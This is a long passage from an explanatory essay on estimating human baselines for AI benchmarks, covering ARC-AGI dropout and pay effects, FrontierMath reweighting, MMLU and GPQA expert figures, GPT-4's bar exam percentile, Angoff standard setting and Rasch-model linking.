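| One | 59.9% | 47.8% | 41.6% to 54.6% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% | 52.4% to 65.4% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% | 55.9% to 68.9% |

The same people averaged 47.8%, 60.2% or 64.2% on the same evaluation tasks, depending on how many attempts were counted. Using 64.2% as the human baseline for a system that gets two answers sets the threshold 4 points too high. A second attempt also helped people more than it helped the system built on GPT-4o that LeGris and colleagues compared them with. That system scored 38.5% with one answer and 42.0% with two, so the human lead grew from 9 points to 18. This may be partly because people knew their first answer was wrong before they gave a second, while a system that submits both answers at once doesn't have that information.

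The evaluation tasks were clearly harder, with success rates 12 points lower at each number of attempts. People also spent longer on them, almost 7 minutes each compared with just over 4. The reason they were harder is unclear. Within the evaluation set, grid size had almost no correlation with the success rate (−0.02). This suggests that slips of the mouse don't explain the difference, even though the evaluation tasks have larger answer grids (235 cells on average compared with 136) and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

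The 95% interval around the 64.2% average is at most about ±3 points. People attempted all 400 evaluation tasks, so there is no error from sampling tasks as long as the claim is about those 400. There is some error from sampling people, but it has an upper limit. With an average of 64.2%, the standard deviation of people's scores would be greatest, at 48 points, if everyone solved either all their tasks or none. Dividing that by √946 gives a standard error of 1.6 points.

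The results for single tasks are much less precise. The standard deviation of the success rates across evaluation tasks was 22.8 points, but with only ten people per task, some of that is luck. Without the variation expected from chance, the spread in real difficulty is about 18 points. Five of the 400 tasks were solved by nobody, but they may still be solvable. If one person in five can solve a task, ten people will all miss it about 11% of the time. At least one person solved each of the other 395 tasks, so the panel score is 98.8%, compared with an average of 64.2%.

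A few tasks have more than one test grid, and LeGris and colleagues used only the first, which probably made the test slightly easier for people than the benchmark's own. They disclosed this and released all 15,744 attempts, so others can calculate different statistics. They published the dataset in 2025 in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Data*.

### What 242 unfinished sessions did to the estimate

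Of the 946 people in the evaluation group, 242 did not finish. Many of them had done some of their tasks, so a smaller share of the expected answers, 13.3%, was missing. Most gave no reason for leaving. LeGris and colleagues suggest that some may have found the tasks too hard or boring, had technical trouble or run out of time.

The 64.2% figure averages only the answers people gave. To see how much the missing answers could matter, LeGris and colleagues added random tasks for each person who had done fewer than five, bringing the total to five, and counted all the added tasks as failures. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average was 55.9%. When they repeated the procedure counting the added tasks as successes, the average was 68.9%.

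The simulation is hardly necessary, because simple arithmetic gives nearly the same range. If *p* is the observed average and *m* the share of answers that are missing, then

- the lowest possible average is (1 − *m*) × *p* = 0.867 × 64.2% = 55.7%
- the highest possible average is (1 − *m*) × *p* + *m* = 55.7% + 13.3% = 69.0%.

The width of the range is just the share of missing answers.

This is why the range is not a confidence interval, although it looks like one in a table. A confidence interval describes sampling error at a stated level, such as 95%, and narrows as more people take part. The dropout range has no probability attached, and it would still be 13 points wide if LeGris and colleagues had tested 9,460 people and lost the same share of answers. It also excludes sampling error. Extending both ends by 3 points to account for that gives a range from about 53% to 72%.

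Some values in the range are also more believable than others. LeGris and colleagues call both ends somewhat unrealistic, since there is no reason to think that the people who left would have failed every remaining task, or solved every one. If they would have solved half of them, the average for the whole group would be 62.3%, and if they would have solved 30%, it would be just under 60%. People who leave are more likely to be struggling than people who stay, so the true figure for everyone who started is probably a little below 64.2%. But this is a guess, because most of the people who left gave no reason.

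The range for the training set, 73.3% to 77.2%, looks too narrow. It spans only 3.9 points, although 7.5% of the answers were missing. This is probably because the simulation filled each record only up to five tasks, while the first 241 people had been assigned ten. Counting all the missing answers would give a range of about 70.5% to 78%.

### Low effort, and what money can do about it

H-ARC's participants received $10 each, or about $21 an hour for an average session on the evaluation set. One of each participant's five tasks was also picked at random, and they earned a $1 bonus if they had solved it and described its rule adequately. Solving one more task therefore raised the expected bonus by 20 cents, for almost 7 minutes of work. Anyone who tried hard on a difficult puzzle did so mostly out of interest or conscientiousness.

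LeGris and colleagues write that the averages reflect what a paid internet worker will typically do at the study's rate of pay, and that a different payment scheme or a broader population might give different results. They distinguish this performance from competence, meaning whether people can solve the puzzles at all, and think their evidence on competence will last longer.

Low effort almost certainly pulled the average down, but the data put some limit on how far. In the evaluation group, 16.7% of participants solved none of the tasks they tried. Excluding all of them as slackers would raise the average from 64.2% to roughly 77%. That is close to a worst case for slacking that results in a score of zero, and it is surely too high, because some of those people must have tried and failed. It doesn't account for people who solved the easy tasks and gave up on the hard ones, and there is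 no good way to count them from scores alone. Low effort may also explain some of the 9.2% of wrong answers that copied a grid already on the screen, though others may have been honest guesses. The long times per task also suggest that most people were trying.

The 64.2% figure is a fair estimate of what such workers do for ordinary pay, which may be the right comparison for a system that would replace them in ordinary work. It is too low as an estimate of what they are able to do. Developers in such comparisons usually try to get the best score they can from the machine. The developer of the GPT-4o system, for example, drew about 8,000 attempts at a program from the model before choosing which answers to submit. Basing the threshold on unmotivated people and pushing the system to its limit both shift the result in the machine's favour.

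*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends strong incentives, such as bonuses for high scores, and states that their design can substantially affect performance. In its fictional example, experts earn $200 an hour, plus $50 for a score above 60%, $100 above 70% and $200 above 80%. Under this scheme, an expert who expects to score about 65% gains nothing from a few more correct answers. A fixed payment for each correct answer would reward effort at every level. Researchers can also ask participants how hard they tried, although people who are paid to try have a reason to say they did. In the *STREAM (ChemBio)* example, 14 of the 15 experts rate their effort at 8 out of 10 or higher.

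To find out how much effort matters on a benchmark, researchers can randomly offer participants a small or a large bonus and compare the average scores. If tripling the bonus adds 1 point, the baseline is fairly robust. If it adds 10, the baseline depends substantially on pay, and researchers should state the bonus on which the threshold is based. Measuring the effect requires a reasonably large sample. With a standard deviation of 24 points, as in the example of five items per person, a comparison of two groups of 100 has a standard error of 3.4 points, so it would usually detect a 10-point effect and usually miss a 3-point one.

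Money can motivate people to check their answers, finish the test and persist with hard items, but it can't give them knowledge they lack, make a confusing interface clear or make a sample of crowd workers representative of adults in general. A generous bonus may also change who signs up, if word gets around among people who are good at puzzles. Larger bonuses make cheating more profitable too, so researchers running remote studies have more reason to worry that participants will paste the questions into a chatbot.

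## Estimating the baseline from partial or borrowed human data

Few benchmarks get a study like H-ARC. A developer is more likely to have human results on a few of the items, on a similar exam, or from the experts who checked the questions before release. The developer can estimate the human baseline from any of these, but the estimate is only as good as the assumption that connects those results to the benchmark.

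### Reweighting by difficulty: the FrontierMath competition

Suppose people have tried only some of the items, and those items are harder or easier overall than the full benchmark. Using their average unchanged would repeat the mistake of applying ARC-AGI's training-set figure to harder puzzles. Reweighting tries to remove the difference. It sorts the items into difficulty levels, takes people's success rate at each level, and weights it by that level's share of the full benchmark:

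estimated score = sum over levels of (share of full benchmark × success rate on the items tried).

This works if the items people tried at each level are about as hard as the ones they didn't try.

The research institute Epoch AI, which developed FrontierMath, used the method in 2025. It invited about 40 strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts to a competition at MIT, divided them into eight teams of four or five, and gave each team 4.5 hours to solve 23 FrontierMath problems. The teams could use the internet and write code but could not use generative AI. Winning teams received up to $1,000, and other participants received $150.

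The average team solved 19% of the problems, or 4.4 out of 23, and individual teams ranged from 13% to 26%. Counting every problem that at least one team solved raises the human score to 35%, or eight problems. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, the model they competed against, solved five, or 22%. Epoch AI thinks 19% is a little low as a human baseline because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced fields, and 35% is too high because it gives people eight tries at each problem and the model only one. The time limit probably also lowered the human scores, since a team that worked on every problem together had less than 12 minutes for each.

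The competition had a different mix of problems from the benchmark, which had 300 problems at the time. The number of problems in each tier follows from the percentages.

| Tier | Problems in the competition | Share of the competition | Share of the benchmark | Points one solved problem adds after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (about undergraduate level) | 4 | 17% | 20% | 5.0 |
| 2 (about graduate level) | 3 | 13% | 40% | 13.3 |
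| 3 (about research level) | 16 | 70% | 40% | 2.5 |

Before reweighting, every problem is worth 4.3 points. Afterwards, one Tier 2 problem counts as much as five Tier 3 problems. Reweighting raises the team average from 19% to about 30%, and the share of problems solved by at least one team from 35% to 52%. Epoch judged that the most informative human baseline for FrontierMath is between 30% and 50%.

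Epoch AI also published a check that undermines these numbers. The same reweighting predicts that o4-mini-medium would score about 37% on the full benchmark, but it scored 19%. The prediction may be too high because it depends heavily on two problems. Based on the table, five solved problems give 37% only if one is in Tier 1, two are in Tier 2 and two are in Tier 3, so the two Tier 2 problems account for almost 27 of the 37 points. If the model had missed one of them, the prediction would have been 23%.

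Epoch suggests that the Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems in the competition may have been easier than others in the same tiers. This is plausible, because the organisers chose problems accessible to good undergraduates, and graduate-level problems that undergraduates can solve are probably easier than most. But chance could also explain the gap. The standard error of a reweighted score is roughly √(Σ *w*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *w* is a tier's share of the benchmark, *p* is the success rate in that tier and *n* is the number of problems tried. For o4-mini-medium this is about 12 points, so the 18-point gap is only one and a half standard errors.

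Both explanations weaken the human estimate. All eight teams faced the same three Tier 2 problems, so the number of teams doesn't make those problems more representative. If the method inflated the human scores in the same proportion as the model's, correcting for it would lower 30% to about 15% and 52% to about 27%. This correction wouldn't be safe to adopt, since people and models may find different problems easy, but it shows how little support there is for 30% as a lower limit.

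The raw comparison is more reliable than the adjusted one: on the same 23 problems, strong teams and o4-mini-medium performed about equally well.

A better design would draw the problems at random within each tier, in proportion to the benchmark. With 23 problems, that means about five from Tier 1 and nine from each of the others. But people would then face problems in fields they had never studied, which Epoch wanted to avoid because it was more interested in reasoning than knowledge. Whatever the design, the developer should apply the same reweighting to several models' results and compare the predictions with their scores on the full benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have added little to this comparison, since it solved the same five problems in preliminary tests.

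AI systems have since exceeded this range on at least one measure. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists an October 2025 finding that models had solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once. That figure pools many attempts, so the 52% for all the teams is a closer comparison than the 30% for one team. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematics benchmarks. The human figures are also for an older version of the test. Epoch has since corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

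### Reweighting the people

The same arithmetic can adjust for an unrepresentative sample of people, as in the earlier example that combined the average scores for each level of education. But this adjustment requires a score for every group, and a small study may have tested nobody over 60 or nobody outside one country.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* tries to fill such gaps with language models. A model receives a question, the share of the tested group that answered it correctly, and descriptions of that group and the target population. It estimates the share of the target population that would answer correctly. To test the method, the researchers took subgroups from existing studies, such as younger participants or those from one country, and asked five models to predict the known results for all participants.

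On ICAR, a collection of public reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. The subgroup's unadjusted success rate would have been off by 6.8 points, so the adjustment helped. On TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren, the error was 12 to 16 points. The predictions there had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates, so by that measure the adjustment made the estimates worse.

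The researchers attribute the weaker TIMSS results to more varied content and differences between countries, and they expect better models to improve them. The real task is harder than this test, because the test used each subgroup to predict a total that included it, while the method is meant to estimate results for the whole world population, most of which resembles no group in the data. The estimate could be too high or too low, and the paper reports that the error grows with cultural distance. Anyone who uses the method should first test whether the model can predict the scores of a held-out group that differs substantially from the others.

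### MMLU's estimate of expert accuracy

Developers can also borrow results from exams that people already take. MMLU, long one of the most widely quoted tests of language models, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) gives human figures of 34.5% for crowd workers and about 89.8% for experts.

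The first figure comes from testing workers. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25% on average. If the workers guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew only about 13% of the answers.

The second figure, 89.8%, combines estimates of expert accuracy across MMLU's subjects, made without having experts take the test. Where possible, Hendrycks and colleagues used the scores of real exam-takers at the 95th percentile. For the US Medical Licensing Examination, this was around 87%, which they used as the expert estimate for MMLU's professional medicine questions. For subjects without such data, they made what they call an "educated guess".

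This assumes that people would do as well on MMLU's questions as on the exams. That is uncertain because students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material, which may be easier or harder than the real exams. The guesses add more uncertainty. If the scores for half the subjects were guesses that were 4 points too high, the overall figure would be 2 points too high.

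The choice of percentile matters more. Suppose scores on an exam are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 points (an invented but reasonable figure), and the 95th percentile is 87%. The median is then 1.645 standard deviations lower, at about 74%. The 89.8% figure is therefore probably well above what a typical exam-taker in each subject would score. It is in effect the score of a team of 57 excellent candidates, each answering questions on their own subject. A combined score for specialists on Humanity's Last Exam would likewise describe a team rather than any real person.

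Later users of the figure did not always make this clear. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Gopher model, lists 89.8% as "average human expert performance". It explains that the figure is an estimate for each task, averaged over tasks. The word "average" correctly describes this calculation, but many readers will take it to mean the average expert, who would probably score lower than 89.8%.

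The choice of human standard affects when AI appears to have reached expert level. When OpenAI published its o1 results in September 2024, it reported MMLU scores of 88.0% for GPT-4o and 90.8% for o1. GPT-4o fell just short of the 89.8% standard and o1 passed it, but both would probably have scored well above a threshold based on median exam-takers. GPT-4o's 1.8-point shortfall is also smaller than the error that a few poor guesses could introduce into the 89.8% estimate. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* paper on Humanity's Last Exam, reports that current systems score above 90%, so the choice no longer matters for them.

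Researchers could test the estimate by giving a hundred MMLU medicine questions to people who had recently taken the licensing exam, asking for their official scores, and checking whether those near the 95th percentile get about 87% right. Repeating this in three or four subjects would show whether exam results predict MMLU scores at all.

### How the comparison group changed GPT-4's bar exam result

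When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, examined the source of that percentile. GPT-4's reported score on the Uniform Bar Exam was 298 out of 400. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure, but 298 is close to the 90th percentile on a chart from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois.

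Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and about 282 in July. Martínez compared GPT-4 with three other groups.

| Comparison group | Percentile of a score of 298 | Score needed for the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | Just under the 90th | 300 |
| July test-takers in Illinois | 68th | 320 |
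| First-time test-takers | 62nd | Between 330 and 340 |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45th | 340 |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. Someone who sets a threshold at "the 90th percentile on the bar exam" has to convert that percentile to a score, which could be anything from 300 to 340, depending on the group.

The last two rows require more assumptions than the first two, which come from published charts. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6, and inferred the spread from the pass rate in New York. He then removed everyone below 270, the most common passing score. If *F*(*s*) is the share of first-timers who score below *s*, the percentile among those who passed is

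(*F*(298) − *F*(270)) / (1 − *F*(270)) = (0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.45.

The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, which its table lists for a score of 300. The 45th percentile in the body matches the arithmetic.

The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected the conclusion that its percentile had been overstated, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, which covered an earlier version of the paper. Each row of the table describes a real group, so in a sense none is wrong. But a reader who hears "top 10% of test-takers" in a discussion about replacing lawyers will not think of people retaking an exam they failed. For a claim about lawyers, the most relevant group is the people who passed, and GPT-4 scored slightly below the middle of that group.

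Near the middle of a distribution, a small difference in score can also produce a large difference in percentile. Martínez found that GPT-4 answered 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with a minimal prompt and 79.5% with a prompt that included worked examples. That increase moved GPT-4 from about the 48th to the 82nd percentile on that part of the exam among people who passed. Its essay score is even less certain, because the lawyers who graded the essays did not report using an official rubric or having training in bar exam grading.

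A borrowed percentile is accurate only if the exam-takers resemble the intended reference population. If they are weaker, the threshold will be too low and the system's percentile too high, and the reverse holds if they are stronger. The simplest check is to repeat the calculation for every group with data. If the conclusion changes, as it does here, anyone stating the threshold has to say which group it refers to.

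### GPQA and the people who checked its questions

Developers of difficult benchmarks often pay experts to answer one another's questions to check that the answers are right. These validators' scores can serve as a human baseline at no extra cost. The best-known example is GPQA, a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be difficult even for people with internet access. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, despite spending more than half an hour per question on average with full web access.

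One of GPQA's creators wrote in a post on the NYU website that the 65% expert accuracy covers all the questions the team collected, before any filtering. A wrong answer can mean that the expert made a mistake or that the question is faulty. The team read the experts' comments and found that in 25% of the wrong answers, the expert had acknowledged or described their own mistake. Counting those cases as correct gives 65% + 0.25 × 35%, or about 74%.

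The 65% is the experts' actual score, while the 74% is an estimate of how often they agree with the official answer once they recognise their own mistakes. The 74% is therefore more evidence about the questions than a human score. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes it as the experts' accuracy after discounting flawed questions, which confuses faults in the questions with the experts' mistakes.

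Most AI results now use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. To qualify, a question needed correct answers from both expert validators, or from one if the other had made a clear mistake. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a question also qualified only if at most one of three non-experts answered it correctly. This is a sensible way to find difficult but sound questions. However, the validators' answers can't provide a fair baseline for the subset, because they determined which questions are in it.

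Suppose every question is equally hard and each expert has a 65% chance of answering it correctly. Two experts will both be right on 42% of the questions. If the developer keeps only those, the two experts have a perfect score on the final benchmark, but a new expert would still score 65%. Now suppose experts have a 90% chance on half the questions and a 40% chance on the other half. The average is again 65%, but a new expert would score 82% on the selected questions, because most of them come from the easier half. In general, the new expert's expected score is the mean of *p*³ divided by the mean of *p*², where *p* is the chance that an expert answers a given question correctly.

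The filter biases the non-experts' scores in the opposite direction. If each of three non-experts has a 34% chance of answering any question correctly, and the developer keeps only questions that at most one of them got right, they will average 20% on the selected set, which is worse than guessing. New non-experts would still average 34% on the same questions. Reusing the validators' answers therefore makes the gap between experts and non-experts look wider than it would be for new people.

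The remedy is to give the selected questions to people who had no part in choosing them. For *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1, OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. A news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* put their score at just under 70%. This is the better baseline for Diamond because it uses the Diamond questions and avoids the selection bias. But the description "experts with PhDs" does not specify how closely the participants' specialities matched the questions.

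Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* still applies the original figure to the wrong set of questions, giving 65% and 34% as the expert and non-expert scores on Diamond. For experts, the error is only about 5 points, perhaps because removing questions that experts got wrong made the set easier for them, while removing those that non-experts got right made it harder. The error could be larger on another benchmark with the same kind of filter. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) uses 70%, which matches the newly recruited experts' score.

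All these human figures are now far below the best AI scores. As of 1 September 2026, Vals AI listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on Diamond, with 95.45%, and had stopped testing new models on the benchmark. The choice of baseline still affects when AI can be said to have passed human experts. With one answer per question, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73.3% in September 2024, which is above the baselines of 65% and 70% but just below 74%. The full o1 model scored 77.3%, above all three, but this average included 92.8% in physics and only 64.7% in chemistry. We can't tell from an overall human score of 70% whether o1 had passed expert chemists, because that depends on how the chemists did on the chemistry questions.

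## Estimating the baseline from expert judgement and statistical linking

The estimates for FrontierMath, MMLU and GPQA all start from people's scores on some set of questions. Exam boards often have less data, because they may need to set a cut score (the mark that separates a pass from a fail) before any candidate has seen the paper. They can ask experts how hard the questions are, or link the new paper statistically to an old one. A benchmark developer with few human results can use both methods.

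### The Angoff method

The Angoff method is one of the most common ways to set a cut score by judgement. A panel of experts first agrees on a description of the borderline candidate, who only just deserves to pass. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026) had ten medical school lecturers imagine a student who studies an average amount, knows enough for a borderline pass and struggles to score any higher.

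Each judge then reads every item and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer it correctly. Judges who find that hard can picture 100 such candidates and guess how many would be right. The cut score is the average over all judges and items:

cut score = (1 / *JK*) × Σ *p*ⱼₖ

Here *p*ⱼₖ is judge *j*'s estimate for item *k*, *J* is the number of judges, *K* is the number of items, and the sum covers every combination of the two. With invented estimates from three judges for five items, it works like this:

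| Item | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 95% | 88% |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | 85% | 72% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 70% | 57% |
| 4 | 40% | 35% | 60% | 45% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 40% | 23% |
| Mean | 56% | 45% | 70% | 57% |

The cut score is 57%. All three judges ranked the items in the same order of difficulty, but their individual cut scores range from 45% to 70%, so the result depends heavily on who is on the panel.

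Many panels discuss their estimates and then revise them, sometimes after seeing how real candidates did on reused questions. *Insights into the Angoff method*, a simulation study, concludes that a second round is redundant unless the judges get new data. It recommends about 15 judges for a test of 80 or more questions.

A cut score differs from a human baseline. In the exam that Kassab and colleagues studied, the lecturers' cut score was 69%, while the students averaged 74.6%. To estimate a baseline, each judge would instead estimate the share of the reference population that would solve each item. The same arithmetic then gives an estimate of the average individual score. The borderline candidate also has no obvious counterpart on a reasoning benchmark, because nobody has agreed what minimally competent general intelligence looks like.

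The bookmark method replaces the item-by-item estimates with a single decision. Judges get a booklet of items ordered from easiest to hardest, and each judge places a bookmark where the borderline candidate's chance of success drops below a stated level, often two thirds. A statistical model converts the bookmarked item's difficulty into a cut score. This is quicker, but the order normally comes from test-takers' answers, so a developer without human results would have to order the items by judgement or by how AI models did on them.

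### How well experts judge difficulty

In *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, Impara and Plake (1998) had 26 teachers predict how their own sixth-grade students, 724 in all, would do on a 50-item science test. The predictions were not very accurate for the students as a whole and were worse for the borderline students. A panel of AI researchers estimating how American adults would do on abstract puzzles would know those adults much less well than these teachers knew their students.

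The typical error on a single item is large. In *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, eight judges' estimates were off by 14 percentage points on average.

In *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?*, Benton (2020) found that experts predicted difficulty only weakly even when they only had to say which of two questions was harder. Benton compared their judgements with results from six mathematics exam papers, each taken by more than 5,000 students. The correlation between judged and actual difficulty ranged from 0.26 to 0.57 in absolute value. Predictions based on the judgements had a typical error of about 20 points per item, only slightly better than guessing that every item was of average difficulty. For most exam papers, the judgements were about as informative as the results of one randomly chosen student, and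 the results of five students were almost certain to be more informative.

A baseline is an average over items, so if the errors on 100 items were independent and each about 20 points, the average would be off by only about 2 points. Error that affects all the items in the same direction is more serious, because it doesn't shrink as the benchmark gets longer.

The lecturers' estimates show how large that problem can be. Their individual cut scores ranged from 59% to 81%. If the students' scores were normally distributed, the most lenient judge would have failed about 15% of them and the strictest about 67%. Kassab and colleagues split the variation in the estimates into parts, which gives this standard error for the panel's cut score:

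√(52.6/10 + 209.5/(10 × 120)) = 2.3 points.

The 52.6 is the variance due to some judges being stricter than others overall, and the 209.5 is the variance due to disagreement about particular items, including random error. Although the second figure is four times as large, averaging over 120 items nearly eliminates it. Nearly all the remaining error comes from differences in strictness, which only more judges can reduce. Bringing the standard error down to 1 point would take about 54 judges. The standard error measures only disagreement between judges, so it doesn't include the error that arises if the whole panel overestimates how well people would do.

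A panel's judgement can be far from a plausible result, as the British exam for physicians, MRCP(UK), shows. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* (McManus, Chis and colleagues, 2014) describes the exam's earlier system, in which examiners made Angoff estimates but also agreed in advance on an acceptable range for the pass rate. In 9 of 24 sittings of Part 2, no pass mark in the range the judges supported gave an acceptable pass rate, compared with only 1 of 16 sittings of Part 1. The paper also cites research suggesting that judges rely too heavily on past results when they have them, and that their judgements are close to random without them. Benton's correlations point to the same weakness but do not support so harsh a conclusion.

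However, testing a modest number of people may not be more accurate than using a good panel of judges. *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests* (Bramley, 2020) simulates using judges and using student results to carry a cut score from one 60-mark test to another. When the correlation between judged and actual difficulty was 0.6, which Bramley considers typical of Angoff studies, the judges' cut score was within one mark of the correct one about half the time. The cut score based on the results of 90 randomly chosen students per test was that close between 60% and 70% of the time. When the 90 students came from only three schools, their results were no more accurate than the judges.

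The simulation was generous in assuming that the judges were right on average. Bramley cites evidence that real judges overestimate the difficulty of easy items and underestimate that of hard ones. On a benchmark of mostly hard items, this bias would make the estimated human score too high.

### The Rasch model and anchor items

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that separate how able a test-taker is from how hard an item is. The simplest is the Rasch model, in which each person has one number for ability, *θ*, and each item has one number for difficulty, *b*. The chance of a correct answer is

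P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*))).

Someone whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower.

The Rasch model lets examiners compare people who took different tests, provided the tests share some questions, called anchor items. MRCP(UK) switched its Part 1 to this method in 2008. The examiners first fitted the model to all the papers since 2004 together, using only the results of UK graduates, and set those candidates' average ability at 500. On this scale, the existing pass mark was 521. Each new paper then reused some old questions with known difficulties. The examiners used the answers to those questions to estimate the new candidates' ability, then the difficulty of the new questions, and finally the percentage on the new paper that corresponded to 521. After the switch,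 Part 1 results predicted Part 2 results better than before, though a before-and-after comparison in one exam can't rule out other causes.

In a benchmark, AI models can replace the earlier candidates, since running them on every item costs little. The developer estimates each item's difficulty from the models' answers, gives people a few anchor items, estimates their ability, and calculates their expected score on the whole benchmark.

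Suppose a benchmark has 100 items at four levels of difficulty. People take 12 of them, four at each of the three easier levels, and average 61%. An ability of 0.5 produces that average, because it gives expected success rates of 82%, 62% and 38% at the three levels.

| Difficulty (*b*) | Chance of success if *θ* = 0.5 | Anchor items | Items in the benchmark | Expected number solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
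| −1 | 82% | 4 | 10 | 8.2 |
| 0 | 62% | 4 | 20 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 38% | 4 | 30 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 18% | 0 | 40 | 7.3 |
| Total | | 12 | 100 | 39.2 |

The estimated human score is 39%, well below the 61% on the anchors. Reweighting by difficulty tier couldn't have produced this figure because nobody tried an item from the hardest tier. The Rasch model estimates performance on that tier by assuming that the chance of success falls along a particular curve as items get harder. It would be safer to include some of the hardest items among the anchors.

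The 39% is also the expected score of one person of typical ability, rather than the group's average. If abilities in the group have a standard deviation of 1, an average of 61% on the anchors implies a group average of about 42% on the benchmark, because the strongest people gain more on the hard items than the weakest lose. With multiple-choice questions, the developer would also have to allow for guessing, because an 18% chance of success is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

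### Why a scale built only from models has no place for people

The Rasch formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so whoever builds it has to choose them.

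Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) provide an example in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, which tests behaviour such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests. They had nine language models answer each item 40 times and set zero on the scale at the models' average ability. A new model can then be placed on the scale by answering the anchor items, but the data do not show whether a typical person would be at −2 or +4.

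*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses models' scores to put models and benchmarks on one scale, has the same limitation. A high position on the scale means that a system outperforms other systems. Marking a human level on it requires human scores on at least some of the same benchmarks, and those scores have to put people at a consistent position on the scale.

### Do people and models find the same items hard?

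Anchor items can place people on the models' scale only if each item has the same difficulty for people and models. Test developers call this parameter invariance. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) explains that an item whose difficulty differs between groups has differential item functioning, and that developers may exclude it to make the test more valid.

The most direct evidence comes from *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), in which 21 language models answered questions from four exams that real students had also taken. Li, Chen and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to the language models' answers to estimate how difficult each question was for them, then compared these estimates with the questions' difficulty for students. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for both groups, and 0 would mean no relationship.

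| Exam | Rank correlation between model and human difficulty | Items that at least 90% of models solved | The same share among the third of items hardest for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

These results give some support for a shared order of difficulty. All four correlations are positive, and at most 1.3% of the items on any exam were easy for people but too hard for most of the models. But the relationship is too weak to use for linking. On the medical exam, nearly all the models could solve most of the questions that students found hardest.

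The correlations are weak partly because of a ceiling effect. When almost every model solves three quarters of the items, their answers contain little information about which of those items are harder. The correlations might be higher on a benchmark where models score around 50%, but this would need to be checked. Results from exam questions are also weak evidence about puzzles or research mathematics.

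People can outscore an AI system on one kind of test and fall far below it on another. Crowd workers in the H-ARC study solved 60% of ARC-AGI's public evaluation puzzles with two attempts, while other crowd workers scored 34.5% on MMLU. Systems that used GPT-4o scored 42% and 88%, respectively. A scale of GPT-4o-era models would therefore place crowd workers above GPT-4o if they were linked through ARC-AGI, but far below it if they were linked through MMLU.

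In the worked example, suppose the 40 items hardest for models are only moderately hard for people, with a difficulty of 0 instead of 2. People would then solve 25 of them instead of 7, and their score on the benchmark would be 57% instead of 39%. The 12 anchor items would not reveal the mistake, because none of them came from that level.

A developer can test the assumption if people have answered enough items. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) does a similar test on translated benchmarks. It uses the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varies least between languages to align the English difficulty scale with that of another language, then checks which of the other items have shifted. The same procedure would work with people and models in place of two languages. But if many items shift, removing them isn't a good solution, because they still count towards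 the benchmark score.

### Language models as judges and stand-ins

Since experts are expensive, researchers have tried having language models estimate difficulty. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, had six models judge questions from two American exams, one for doctors and one for physician assistants. The models rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 and chose the harder question in each of more than 10,000 pairs per exam. The choices were more informative than the ratings. Making 10 to 15 comparisons per question was nearly as informative as making 40, but more comparisons did not make up for a model's poor judgement.

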